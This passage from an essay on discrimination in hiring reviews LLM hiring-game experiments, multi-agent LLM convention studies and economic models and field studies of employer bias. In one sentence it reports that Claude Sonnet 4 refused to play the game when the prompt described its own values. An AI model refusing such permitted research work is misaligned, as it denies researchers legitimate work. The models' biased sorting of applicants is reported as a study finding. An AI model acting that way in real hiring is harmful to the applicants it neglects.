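Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts is an exception, because it sorted the groups very sharply but scored only 0.30 on this measure. If each group had been completely confined to one class of job, that score would mean a group landed in the same class in two games 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. By the same rough estimate, o3's score of 0.48 means this happened about half the time. These models seem to have had some preferences before the games began.

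A further test looked only at first choices. Five of the frontier models, excluding the two reasoning models, each filled a single vacancy in a fresh conversation, twenty times for each of the twenty jobs. Wu and colleagues pooled each model's 400 choices and found that the stratification index was always below the 0.25 of random assignment. That comparison is too lenient, because 0.25 is the score for forty random hires. Random choices would score about 0.02 over 400 hires, since chance differences between groups shrink as the number of hires grows. With chain-of-thought prompts, the models scored between 0.03 and 0.08, which is close to no association. With direct prompts, Qwen reached 0.19 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.23. A small initial preference like this can grow during a game because it determines which group gets the first chance to succeed.

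The result changed when Wu and colleagues replaced the invented peoples with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that Americans associate with each group, such as surgeon, janitor, housekeeper and programmer. Every applicant was still equally likely to succeed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified strongly, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but the consistency measure fell to between 0.14 and 0.30 because the same groups now tended to get the same jobs in every game. This suggests that the models learned stereotypes in training.

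This limits what the main finding can explain. When bias forms during a game, different firms end up with different favourites, and whether arbitrary choices by many selectors then cancel out is a separate question. Where stereotypes already exist, a shared model is likely to push all the firms in the same direction. Every group in these games succeeded equally often wherever the model tried it, so learning from results might have corrected the stereotypes, but forty rounds did not produce an even spread.

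### Changing the prompt, the odds and the information

Asking models to reason before answering reduced stratification in most frontier models, though often by too little to rule out chance. Every model still stratified far more than random assignment would.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also did little. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for the four frontier models that allowed it. They used only direct prompts because the written reasoning turned to gibberish after seven to ten rounds. Only Qwen's score fell by a statistically significant amount, and at 0.91 it was still slightly above the human average. This is probably because the models already assigned nearly all the probability to one choice. If the odds of a model choosing Aimas over Rekus are 999 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they are still about 100 to 1 at 1.5.

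The models also sorted people in settings other than hiring. In one, the model placed refugees from four very small peoples of Russia, the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, in Canadian cities. In another, it assigned conscripts to military camps. Neither setting offered points, and the average scores were 1.13 and 1.26. The camps were identified only by number and grouped into four branches, so the models didn't need jobs with a reputation for warmth or competence to sort people. Running the hiring game through ReAct, a common method for having a model alternate between reasoning and using a tool, didn't help either. GPT-4o scored 1.11 with ReAct and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

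Cutting the success rate to 10 per cent had a larger effect, as it did with human players, though its size varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 with direct prompts and 0.31 with chain-of-thought prompts. Only GPT-4o with direct prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain-of-thought prompts fell below random assignment. Wu and colleagues left the reasoning models out of this test because of the cost.

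Few employers see nine hires in ten fail, so another experiment used more realistic success rates. These were GPT-4o's own estimates of the percentage of the population that could succeed in each job, which ranged from 6 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o then scored 0.82 with direct prompts and 0.60 with chain-of-thought prompts, both again well above random assignment.

Real applications contain more than a group label. In the refugee setting, Wu and colleagues added details drawn at random for each person. Age lowered the stratification index by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59 and both together by 0.70. Details with no obvious bearing on resettlement generally lowered it less: hair colour by 0.25, tattoo shape by 0.44 and both by 0.42. Even with the more useful details, Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7, while most of the other models came close to random assignment.

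This is encouraging for hiring, where CVs usually provide a good deal of information about a person. But the index in this test measures only sorting by ethnic group. A model that attributes early successes to a college degree rather than to being Ket may then sort people by education on equally weak evidence.

### Appeals to fairness and a bonus for variety

Wu and colleagues also tried adding appeals to fairness and diversity to the prompt. One version added "Try to be fair in your decisions." Another stated that the model valued equality and fairness, among other things, and a third described Toma City as a place with a shared norm of valuing diversity. These appeals sometimes reduced stratification, but none did so reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when given the prompt about its own values.

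Paying for variety worked much better. In this version the mayor offers a bonus on top of the point for a successful hire. If the consultant has already hired k people from a group for that class of job, hiring another earns

1/(1 + k).

The first Aima in the doctors' class brings a bonus of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33, while the first Reku still brings 1. With this bonus, almost every combination of model and prompt stratified less than random assignment and less than people with the same incentive, with Gemini the exception.

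The bonus is large. If each class has ten vacancies, giving all ten to one group earns 2.9 bonus points, while dividing them as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Over the four classes the difference is 15 points, compared with an average of 36 points from successful hires. An even spread scores best under these rules, so the result shows that the models pursue variety when it is part of the goal, not that they have become more curious about the groups. In the published prompts, the message after each round reports only the point for a successful hire, so the models seem to have responded to the description of the bonus without seeing the points it earned them.

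An employer could write such a goal into a prompt in a few minutes, which makes it more practical than changing the success rate. Whether employers ought to explore, and who should bear any resulting losses, is a separate moral question.

### When the groups do differ

Wu and colleagues warn that the bonus can do harm if the groups are not identical. In a version of the game where each group really was best suited to one class of job, the bonus lowered the success rate because it penalised correct choices. A selector that doesn't know in advance whether the groups in its city are identical can't tell whether the bonus will help.

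The size of the loss depends on how far the groups differ. In another experiment, each group succeeded 90 per cent of the time in its best class of job, 75 per cent in its worst, and 80 and 85 per cent in the other two. Perfect matching would give 36 successes in forty hires, and an even spread would give 33. Those three lost successes are a real loss, though a selector could avoid it only by finding out which group was best at which class of job.

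The models did not learn which group was best for each job. After forty rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group 26 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25 per cent, and they named the worst group 23 per cent of the time. Giving them eighty rounds, and telling them so, made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that early feedback influences the models too easily. But the failure is partly due to the task. It takes about a hundred trials of each group to reliably distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from a 75 per cent one. Eighty rounds provide only about twenty vacancies in each class of job, shared among four groups, so even a strategy of trying each group equally often would not have done very well.

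A better criticism is that the models sorted people confidently when nobody could have learned enough to justify doing so. This weakens any defense of the models that relies on the first answer to the question of injustice, which excuses optimal choices based on accurate beliefs. Their choices did not worsen results when the groups were identical, but when the groups differed, their answers about which was best were hardly more accurate than guesses.

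### Agents that deal with one another

Each game in Toma City has a single consultant who never hears from any other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, instead studied many language-model agents interacting without central control. The agents settled on population-wide conventions, and strong collective biases could emerge even when individual agents showed none. A committed minority could also bring the rest over to a different convention.

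Those experiments studied shared conventions, not hiring, so they don't show that hiring agents would agree on which group to neglect. But they do mean we can't safely assume that separate games would still differ if the agents could see or discuss one another's choices. Testing each agent alone, as Wu and colleagues did, would miss a bias that arises only when agents interact.

### What deployed hiring adds

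Yildirim cites a ManpowerGroup survey in which more than 90 per cent of companies used AI somewhere in recruitment. That figure covers many kinds of software, and it doesn't measure how many firms let a language model choose candidates and then tell the model how those candidates turned out.

The bias in Toma City depends on that last step. Like the human players, the models got an accurate result immediately after each choice, which employers rarely do, and all forty results remained visible to them. An employer's judgement of a hire may reflect a bad manager or a weak market as much as the person. A model that screens each application in a fresh conversation, with no record of earlier hires, cannot form a bias in this way, although it can still apply one from its training.

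Slow feedback might weaken the effect, but it might also leave a model relying on only a few results for months at a time, and these models needed very few to produce the effect. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because Wu and colleagues did not delay, obscure or withhold any results.

Evidence from real screening doesn't isolate this mechanism. Stanford (2026) describes an analysis that found bias against Black and Asian candidates in 4 million applications screened by an AI-based tool. In some cases, the tool also rejected the same person from several jobs more often than the researchers would expect if each company had assessed the person separately. The researchers don't yet know the cause. It could be stereotypes in the training data, differences in the applications, or learning from earlier hires. Only the last would make the tool resemble the consultant in Toma City.

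## False beliefs about groups that hiring does not correct

A consultant in Toma City knows only each candidate's group. Most employers also have a CV, a test score or a reference, which they have to learn how to read. In Komiyama and Noda's model of a hiring market, firms can keep misreading one group's applications even though no firm is prejudiced and the groups are identical.

### Firms that share their records

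Komiyama and Noda imagine N firms that hire one after another. Each firm fills one vacancy and then leaves the market. A fixed number of candidates from each of two groups, a majority and a minority, apply for every vacancy. The firm can see each candidate's group and characteristics, such as exam results, but not the candidate's skill. In the simplest case there is one characteristic, x, and

skill = θ × x + chance,

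where θ is the amount of skill that each point of x stands for. The true θ is the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that. They estimate it separately for each group, using the records of everyone hired so far, which all firms share. Each firm then predicts every candidate's skill and hires the one with the highest prediction. Every firm is therefore a greedy selector.

An error can enter the records at the start, when the first few firms hire fixed numbers of workers from each group. Suppose that the true θ is 1 and that the minority's only early hire has an x of 3. This worker's skill should be about 3 but is, by bad luck, 1.33. The firms' formula, a version of ordinary regression, then estimates the minority's θ at 0.4. With as much chance variation as Komiyama and Noda use in their simulations, an estimate this low or lower occurs about one time in five. The majority has had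 ten early hires, so its estimate is close to 1.

A minority candidate with an x of 7 now has a predicted skill of 2.8 and loses to a majority candidate with an x of 3. Each new hire adds to the majority's record, while the minority's still consists of one bad result. The error prevents the few additional minority hires that would expose it. Komiyama and Noda use the term "perpetual underestimation" for cases where nobody from a group is hired after the initial phase.

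The formula itself adds a small bias towards zero when there is little data. A single hire with an x of 3 who performs exactly as expected gives an estimate of 0.9, not 1. Komiyama and Noda expect essentially the same results from firms that use Bayes' rule instead.

### Why numbers protect the majority

Whether the error lasts depends on how many majority candidates apply for each job. If there is only one, that candidate will sometimes be weak, and the minority candidate will get the job despite the low estimate. The firms see how this worker performs, and the estimate for the minority starts to rise. If there are ten, each with an even chance of being above average, all ten will be below average for only one vacancy in 1,024. At least one nearly always looks good, so the firms rarely hire the minority candidate and the estimate stays low.

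The table continues the example with one minority candidate per vacancy. x varies as it does in the simulations, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The last column gives the average loss, as a share of the best candidate's average skill, if firms never hire from the minority.

| Majority candidates per vacancy | Chance that the minority candidate gets the job while the estimate is 0.4 | Share of jobs the minority would get if firms knew θ | Skill lost if the minority gets no jobs |
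|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 50 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 3 | 1 in 60 | 25 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 14,000 | 9 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

Komiyama and Noda prove two general results about regret, which here means the skill lost because firms did not know θ. With one candidate from each group for every vacancy, expected regret is at most

C × √N,

where C changes only slowly with N. If the number of firms quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the average loss per firm shrinks towards zero.

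The other result assumes one characteristic, one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates per vacancy. That means ten majority candidates in a market of 1,000 firms and twenty in a market of a million. Expected regret is then at least of the order of

c × (N − N₀)/K,

where c is the probability of perpetual underestimation, N₀ the number of initial hires and K the number of candidates per vacancy. Apart from factors that change slowly with N, regret now grows in proportion to the number of firms, so the average loss per firm does not disappear as the market grows.

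"Perpetual" is not quite literal here, because if ten majority candidates apply for every job, however large the market, a minority candidate will eventually get one. In the example this takes 14,000 vacancies on average, and the chance of it happening within the first 1,000 is about 7 per cent, so the correction is too slow to be much use to anyone now looking for work.

The correction also depends on candidates differing from one another. In the balanced case, halving the spread of x in the example makes C about fifty times larger. If candidates did not vary at all, firms could judge them only by their group, as in Toma City.

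Komiyama and Noda simulated 4,000 markets of 1,000 firms, with two minority candidates for each job, and the results matched the proofs. Perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates per job, and became more common as that number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

An early error against the majority does much less damage. Suppose the estimates in the example were reversed, with 0.4 for the majority and 1 for the minority. The best of ten majority candidates would still win about four jobs in ten, and the firms would soon learn their mistake. In Toma City any of the four groups could lose out, but here the minority is much more likely to. Its members also can't look for a firm with a different estimate of them, because all the firms use the same records.

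### What the neglect costs

The consultant loses nothing by neglecting the Rekus, but Komiyama and Noda's firms lose by neglecting the minority, because they can tell candidates apart. Each vacancy has one candidate with the highest expected skill, and a firm that knew θ could identify that person. With ten majority candidates and one from the minority, the best candidate comes from the minority in one of every eleven vacancies on average. In those cases, a firm that misreads the minority's applications hires somebody worse.

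An economist can therefore object to this market on grounds of efficiency alone. Since the groups are identical, any hiring rule that reduces the average loss to zero must also correct the underestimation of the minority. Komiyama and Noda point out that fairness and efficiency would often conflict if the groups differed. They use the result to argue for temporary subsidies and interview quotas.

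But the efficiency objection is weak where exclusion is most likely. In the example with ten majority candidates, the minority loses all its jobs, while employers lose about 1.5 per cent of the skill they could have hired, because the best majority candidate is usually almost as good as the minority candidate the firm passed over. Employers lose more when the groups are the same size, but then the market tends to correct itself. In Toma City, employers lose nothing. If a group's exclusion is unjust in all these cases, wasted skill can't be the main reason.

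Because of this waste, some rejected minority candidates in Komiyama and Noda's market can truthfully say that they were the best applicants for the job and that a firm that read their applications correctly would have hired them. No Reku can say that, because all the candidates were equally likely to succeed.

It is harder to say which firm is at fault. Each one used all the available evidence and chose the candidate who looked best. Hiring from the minority would have produced useful information, but later firms would have benefited from it. The view that an optimal choice based on accurate beliefs wrongs no one does not excuse these firms, because their beliefs about the minority are false. They need the weaker excuse that their beliefs were reasonable given the evidence.

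### Employers with a reason to learn

Lepage (2020), in *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market*, modelled employers who hire in every period and consider what they will learn from each hire. Unlike a firm that hires only once, these employers can gain from experimenting. They know the average productivity of group A but are uncertain about group B's. The two averages are equal, and the employers' first guess about group B is correct.

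Suppose that this guess carries as much weight as two hires, and that an employer's first B worker produces 3 units less than average. The employer then underestimates the group's average productivity by 1 unit. Hiring ten more B workers of average productivity would reduce the error to 0.23, but if the employer stops hiring from group B, the error stays at 1.

Further hiring corrects employers' overestimates of group B, but many underestimates remain because of the hot stove effect, so the errors do not cancel out. Lepage proves that, in the long run, the share of employers who underestimate group B equals group A's share of the workforce. If three-quarters of workers are As, three-quarters of employers end up underestimating Bs.

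The Bs still find work, because wages adjust until everyone has a job. They end up segregated, all working for employers who judge their ability accurately. But their wage still depends on the most reluctant employer needed to give every B a job, and in the long run it stays below what they produce.

Competition does not necessarily correct false beliefs about groups. In simulations for a later version of the model, described in Lepage's *Online Appendix for “Experience-based Discrimination”*, employers who underestimate group B go out of business more often. But the new employers who replace them have no experience of the group, and some come to underestimate it through the same bad luck. The pay gap narrows when firms fail and are replaced more quickly.

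Lepage assumes in the model that employers expect wages to stay as they are and don't try to work out what other employers believe. Employers who asked why their competitors keep hiring Bs might conclude that they had misjudged Bs. Lepage replies that actual wages depend on too many other things for employers to draw that conclusion.

In Lepage's model, unlike Arrow's, the employers' belief about the Bs never comes true. The Bs remain as productive as they were, and the belief survives only because the employers who hold it have stopped testing it.

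Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, tested the idea with online volunteers. Some acted as workers and solved puzzles by finding the two letters that differed between two squares. Others acted as employers and made fifteen hires each, choosing every time between group A, which had 150 workers, and group B, which had 50. Employers earned more when the workers they hired had solved more puzzles.

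The main version had 297 employers. In the appendix, a B hire counts as good if the worker solved more than nine puzzles, the average for group A, and as bad if the worker solved fewer. After a good hire, employers made about 0.7 more hires from group B, and after a bad one about 0.6 fewer, compared with an average of about five further hires. A good or bad hire also raised or lowered their final estimates of group B's productivity by a little over half a puzzle.

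Two variations show that the freedom to avoid a group matters. In one, employers could hire only from group B, and a bad hire had much less effect on their final estimates. In the other, they earned a bonus worth two solved puzzles for each B they hired, and a bad first hire no longer affected later hiring.

Employers also overreacted in about two-fifths of the cases that Lepage could check, changing their estimates by more than Bayes' rule allows. For example, an employer who expects workers to solve nine puzzles might see them solve eight and conclude that the average is seven. In the model, errors last even though employers reason correctly, so real employers may do worse than it predicts.

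### Managers at an American retailer

Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, looked for the same pattern in the records of a large American retailer from 2009 to 2016. The records cover about a million workers in permanent jobs and more than 27,000 managers in over 4,000 stores. The main analysis follows 7,615 managers from their first hire at the firm and includes only their Black and white hires.

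The firm's recruiting process makes it a good place to study individual managers. Candidates apply to the company, not to a particular manager. A human resources officer draws up a shortlist from a common pool, and the department manager interviews the candidates and chooses whom to hire. Managers in the same store therefore choose from much the same applicants, and applicants can't easily avoid a manager with a bad reputation.

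Benson and Lepage had no direct record of what managers thought of their hires, so they inferred it from how long workers stayed. They counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or was fired within three months, and as a good one if the worker stayed at least a year. Replacing workers is expensive, and where sales figures exist, those who stayed longer tended to sell more. Still, the measure is rough, because a good worker may leave early for a better job.

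By this measure, managers' experiences with Black and white workers were similar. In a typical round of hiring, 21 per cent of Black hires and 19 per cent of white hires left within three months, while 9 per cent of Black hires and 11 per cent of white hires stayed for a year. Black workers stayed in the job for an average of 5.6 months and white workers for 6.1.

When a manager's first Black hires left within three months, the Black share of the manager's hires fell by about 14 per cent over the next three rounds of hiring and by about 5 per cent over the three after that, with the six rounds taking a little over a year. A bad start with white workers had no comparable effect, and neither did a good start with Black workers.

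Benson and Lepage estimated the total effect by comparing actual hiring with that of a hypothetical firm whose managers kept hiring Black workers at their first-round rate of 25 per cent. The actual rate was 23.3 per cent. They estimated that managers' first experiences reduced later Black hiring by 7.3 per cent, or about 1,000 hires a year. This estimate is imprecise, only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The evidence that a bad start reduces later Black hiring is stronger than the evidence for the size of the total effect.

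The effect seems limited to the manager who had the bad experience. Other managers' bad experiences in the same store made no measurable difference, which is the opposite of what Komiyama and Noda assume. The managers' errors didn't cancel out, apparently because bad experiences with Black workers had larger and longer-lasting effects than other experiences. Otherwise, if managers learn separately, we might expect some to favour Black applicants and others white ones.

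Benson and Lepage's model explains part of this. Managers hire fewer people from a smaller group, so they have fewer chances to correct a mistake about it. But the model assumes that managers react more strongly to a Black worker's departure and doesn't explain why. Benson and Lepage suggest that managers may know less about Black workers to begin with, or may be quicker to treat one Black worker as typical of the rest.

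The local population may matter too. Over the three rounds after a bad start, hiring of Black workers fell by 46 per cent in areas where relatively few Black people lived and by 13 per cent elsewhere. These estimates are noisy, but the difference is in the direction both explanations predict.

Individual managers had little reason to experiment. According to the 2022 version of *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, the median manager made fewer than fourteen hires in five years, too few to make learning about a group worthwhile. Managers also don't seem to have been penalized for avoiding Black applicants, since those whose early hires went badly went on to hire as many times as the others.

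### Prejudice or experience

A prejudiced manager could produce a similar pattern without learning anything. Such a manager might drive Black workers away by treating them badly, and also avoid hiring more. Benson and Lepage tested several predictions of this explanation.

Managers who took longer than their colleagues to hire a first Black worker were no more likely to have a bad experience with that worker. If prejudice were the cause, the slower managers should have lost that worker early more often. Managers whose earlier Black hires had left quickly were also less likely to lose their current ones, whereas prejudiced managers should have one bad experience after another. Benson and Lepage take the second result to mean that managers demand more from Black applicants after a bad experience, so the ones they hire are stronger than average.

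The effect of a bad experience was also weaker among managers with more hiring experience, which would be odd if the effect came from a fixed dislike. Hiring of Black workers fell even when workers had quit over things a manager doesn't control, such as the company's pay and benefits. The fall was smaller in those cases, so the manager's own behaviour may still account for some of the effect.

Together these checks make fixed prejudice an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Benson and Lepage don't claim that the managers were free of prejudice, and the checks don't show it, because a manager might be prejudiced from the start and still react to experience.

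The records also do not show what managers thought or felt, and nobody asked them how good they thought Black workers were. A manager who hires fewer Black workers after a bad experience may have come to believe that they are less reliable, or may simply have come to dislike working with them. Benson and Lepage count both as effects of experience. The difference matters morally because a false belief may be an honest mistake, but a new dislike of Black workers is prejudice even if it resulted from a bad experience.

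The records also don't show whether the groups were identical before selection, because the similar rates of early departure cover only the people managers hired. If managers held Black applicants to a higher standard and the two applicant groups were identical, Black hires should have stayed longer than white hires. On average, they left slightly sooner. Perhaps the applicant groups differed a little, or Black workers had a harder time once they started, or too few managers applied a higher standard for the effect to show in the averages.

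A small difference between the groups would not justify what these managers did. A gap of two percentage points in early departures is a poor reason to cut Black hiring by 14 per cent, and a manager who has seen one or two people leave cannot know about the gap. But a small difference would matter to anyone who wants to use the retailer as a real-life Toma City. We would have to know how the rejected applicants would have done if hired to tell whether the retailer's groups were equal.

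## Unequal outcomes when employers' beliefs are accurate

In some labour markets, employers' beliefs about each group are accurate, but the groups still have very unequal outcomes. More data would not change this, though it would have corrected the firms that misread the minority's applications. In Arrow's model, for example, members of a group that employers expect less of have less reason to train, which can make the low expectation accurate.

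### Standards and the decision to train

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) develops Arrow's account of self-confirming beliefs into a model of promotion. In Arrow's account, employers pay one group less for the same work, which is illegal and fairly easy to detect. In Coate and Loury's model, employers pay everyone in a job the same wage and discriminate only in whom they choose for the better jobs.

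Suppose firms in Toma City are choosing supervisors. Anyone can do the ordinary work, but only people who have trained make good supervisors. Training costs vary from person to person in the same way in every group, so the groups start out identical. Workers decide whether to train before they know which firm they will deal with. The firm then sees each candidate's group and test result, but not whether the candidate has trained.

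In a simple version, candidates' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a supervisor's job is worth 1 to whoever gets it. A trained candidate's test is clear with probability 0.4 and ambiguous with probability 0.6. An untrained candidate's test is ambiguous with probability 0.3 and a fail with probability 0.7. A trained supervisor gains the firm 1 and an untrained one costs it 3. Firms accept every candidate with a clear result and reject every candidate who fails. They profit from accepting candidates with ambiguous results if more than three-quarters of those candidates have trained.

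Suppose that firms accept ambiguous results from Aimas. A trained Aima is then sure of the job, while an untrained one has a 0.3 chance of it. Training is worth the difference, 0.7, so the 70 per cent of Aimas whose costs are below that will train. Out of 100 Aimas, 51 get an ambiguous result, of whom 42 are trained and 9 are not. Since 82 per cent of the Aimas with ambiguous results are trained, the firms are right to accept them.

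If the same firms refuse Rekus with ambiguous results, an untrained Reku has no chance of being accepted and a trained one has a 0.4 chance, so only 40 per cent of Rekus train. Of every 100 Rekus, 24 trained and 18 untrained ones then get ambiguous results. Only 57 per cent of this group are trained, so the firms are right to refuse them.

| Out of every 100 people | Aimas | Rekus |
|---|---|---|
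| Train | 70 | 40 |
| Train and become supervisors | 70 | 16 |
| Become supervisors without training | 9 | 0 |
| Train but don't become supervisors | 0 | 24 |
| Firms' net gain | 43 | 16 |

Firms correctly believe that 70 per cent of Aimas and 40 per cent of Rekus have trained. Yet 79 per cent of Aimas become supervisors and only 16 per cent of Rekus do, a much wider gap than the one in training. Six in ten of the Rekus who paid for training get no benefit from it.

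The firms' starting beliefs determine which group ends up with more trained workers. In this example, firms that believe more than 60 per cent of a group has trained will accept its ambiguous results, which leads 70 per cent to train, while firms that believe the figure is lower will refuse them, which leads 40 per cent to train. If firms had started out believing 61 per cent for Aimas and 59 per cent for Rekus, without any evidence, the full gap would have appeared in the next set of workers. Small errors after that would not close it, since a firm that came to think 45 per cent of Rekus had trained would still refuse their ambiguous results.

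This arrangement wastes a great deal, unlike the consultant's neglect of the Rekus. Firms gain 43 from every 100 Aimas and 16 from every 100 Rekus. After paying for training, the average Aima is 0.55 better off and the average Reku 0.08. Coate and Loury show that the more optimistic of two self-confirming beliefs is always better for both workers and employers. The Aimas gain nothing from the Rekus' position, because in this model the two groups aren't competing for a fixed number of jobs.

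### Why one firm can't break the pattern

A firm that understood this still could not fix it alone. If it accepted ambiguous results from Rekus while other firms refused them, it would lose 0.71 on each such hire. Its policy wouldn't lead more Rekus to train, because they wouldn't know in advance that they would meet that firm. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in.

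The argument depends on having many firms. If one firm employed all the city's supervisors, it could announce a lower standard for Rekus, wait for them to train, and raise its gain per 100 Rekus from 16 to 43. Coate and Loury similarly argue that an employer promoting its own staff would experiment with different standards if it understood the situation. But an employer that thought Rekus had less aptitude would see no reason to experiment, and its records would seem to support that view every year.

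So a firm can correctly estimate how many Rekus have trained but misunderstand why. Coate and Loury think this mistake is an important part of how stereotypes work in practice, although the model doesn't require it. The firms in the example act only on the number who have trained, so they would make the same choices if they knew why that many had trained.

Later models include other choices that can reinforce a gap. In *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer 2017), firms also have to invest for workers to do well, and workers have to guess whether firms have done so. Workers' expectations about firms can then sustain the gap between groups, just as firms' expectations about workers can. In *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull), the employer decides how carefully to examine each candidate, and can again treat identical people from different groups differently.

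### Blind hiring, quotas and subsidies

If firms had to ignore group membership, Aimas and Rekus would have the same reason to train and the gap would disappear, but both might settle at the lower level. When the groups are equally numerous, 55 per cent of all candidates have trained, which is below the 60 per cent line. Firms would then reject every candidate with an ambiguous result, and training among Aimas would fall to 40 per cent. Both groups would end up at 70 per cent only if Aimas made up more than two-thirds of the candidates. Coate and Loury also doubt that a regulator could enforce such a rule, since it would have to see everything the firm saw about each candidate.

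They focus instead on quotas, meaning a law that requires firms to promote the same share of each group. In some versions of the model, the quota is certain to end the difference in beliefs, and the government could then drop it without changing the outcome. In others it can backfire, as it can in the supervisor example if Rekus make up less than about 9 per cent of candidates. Firms then lose less by promoting some Rekus who failed the test than by turning away Aimas with ambiguous results. At first they promote half of the Rekus who fail. This gives Rekus less reason to train, so the share who do drops from 40 to 35 per cent and keeps falling towards 30. At that point 79 per cent of each group become supervisors, but firms correctly believe that Rekus are less likely to be trained than they were before the quota.

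Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Carlin, Kidd and Pot looked for it in the laboratory in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (2007). They could easily reproduce the good outcome of a quota but not the patronising one, because participants trained more than the theory predicts. They attribute the additional training to a certainty effect, the extra weight that people give to certain outcomes. Fosgerau and colleagues find that a quota can also lead employers to screen the disadvantaged group more carefully, and its members to train more. The patronising equilibrium is possible in theory, but there is little reason to treat it as the usual result of quotas.

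Paying the workers avoids the problem. If every Reku who became a supervisor received a bonus of slightly more than 0.5, over 60 per cent would train even while firms refused ambiguous results. Firms would then find it profitable to accept those results, and the government could phase out the bonus without undoing the change. Paying the same money to firms could have the opposite effect, since they might lower their standards so far that training was no longer worthwhile for workers.

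### Biased managers in French supermarkets

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) provides direct evidence from a French supermarket chain that employers' attitudes can lower the performance of the people they think badly of. The study covered 204 new cashiers in 34 stores over 4,371 working days. The cashiers had six-month contracts and no say in their hours. A computer program set their shifts, so each cashier worked under different managers on different days for reasons unrelated to the cashier. Just over a quarter had names of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, which Glover and colleagues used to identify minority workers because French law forbids asking about ethnicity.

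Glover and colleagues measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test, which records how quickly a person can sort words such as "incompetent" together with North African names, compared with French names. About two-thirds of the managers showed moderate to severe bias. The researchers then compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, using the majority cashiers to account for the possibility that biased managers were simply worse at the job.

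When the manager's bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers were about 1 percentage point more likely to be absent, relative to the change among majority cashiers, a large effect given the average absence rate of 1.6 per cent. On the days they came in, they worked 3.3 minutes less, scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute from an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Glover and colleagues estimate that without the bias these cashiers would have worked, and earned, about 2.5 per cent more.

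Biased managers most likely kept their distance from minority cashiers, who then made less effort. In a later survey, which about half of the cashiers answered, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tills or breaks. They said that biased managers asked them less often to clean, and they were slightly less likely to remember those managers. Cashiers of every background worked faster under managers they remembered.

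Over all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, with the average minority cashier at the 53rd percentile. An auditor who compared only these averages would have found nothing wrong. But on days with unbiased managers, the average minority cashier served 9 per cent more customers than the average majority cashier and ranked at the 79th percentile. This suggests that the chain was hiring stronger candidates from the minority than from the majority, as it would if it had learned to expect less from minority workers than from majority workers with the same CV.

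The 79th-percentile estimate is less certain than the estimated effects of bias on individual days, because few managers were unbiased and it uses about 300 shifts. Cashiers might also have saved their effort for days with managers they preferred, and if so, their average performance would not show how well they could have worked every day. Managers took the test about 17 months after the shifts, so some may have become biased through bad experiences with minority staff, though Glover and colleagues think this unlikely.

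In Coate and Loury's model, low expectations reduce how many people acquire a skill. Training can't explain the supermarket results, because a cashier who is slow on Monday and fast on Tuesday has the same skills on both days. The managers in the study rarely took part in hiring. Glover and colleagues measured how managers' bias affected performance, but they had no records of who got a second contract, so they inferred how performance affected hiring. If that inference is right, the supermarket chain was correct to expect less of a minority applicant than of a majority applicant with the same CV, but only because of how its own managers would treat the minority applicant.

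### Jobs that reveal failures

In both the supervisor and supermarket cases, the disfavoured group actually performs worse once employers act on their beliefs. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, describe a market in which a large gap opens even though nobody's ability changes and employers never misjudge anyone's chances.

The model starts with one job and two workers, an Aima and a Reku. Each has either high or low ability, but nobody knows which, including the workers. The Aima is very slightly more likely to have high ability, and the employer knows both probabilities. The job pays a fixed wage, and the employer can give it to either worker or to neither, and can change her mind at any time. She learns about a worker's ability only while that worker has the job. Both workers are promising enough that she would rather try either one than use an outside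 option.

The outcome depends on what employers can learn about a worker's ability from the job. Everyone expects a pilot to land safely, but a single serious error can end a pilot's career. Bardhi and colleagues follow earlier writers in calling such work a guardian job, and they include prison guards and surgeons doing routine operations in this category. In the simplest version of their model, a low-ability worker fails at random times, on average L times a year, and a high-ability worker never fails.

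The employer starts with the Aima. Each month without a failure makes her more confident in him, so she has no reason to switch. He keeps the job permanently if he has high ability, and until his first failure if he has low ability. The employer hires the Reku only after that failure.

Let p be the chance of high ability, now almost the same for both workers, and let r be the rate at which they discount future pay. Count a whole career in the job as worth 1. A low-ability worker's time in the job is then worth r/(L + r) on average, so the Aima can expect

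p + (1 − p) × r/(L + r).

Once the Reku gets the job, his prospects are the same as the Aima's were at the start. But he gets it only if the Aima has low ability, which has probability 1 − p, and he has to wait for the failure. Waiting reduces the value of everything that follows by a factor of L/(L + r) on average. The Reku's expected earnings as a share of the Aima's are therefore

(1 − p) × L/(L + r).

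If p is 0.8 and L/(L + r) is 0.9, the share is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Those figures would fit a discount rate of 5 per cent a year and a low-ability worker who fails about once every two years. The Aima can expect 0.82 of a full career's earnings, and the Reku 0.15.

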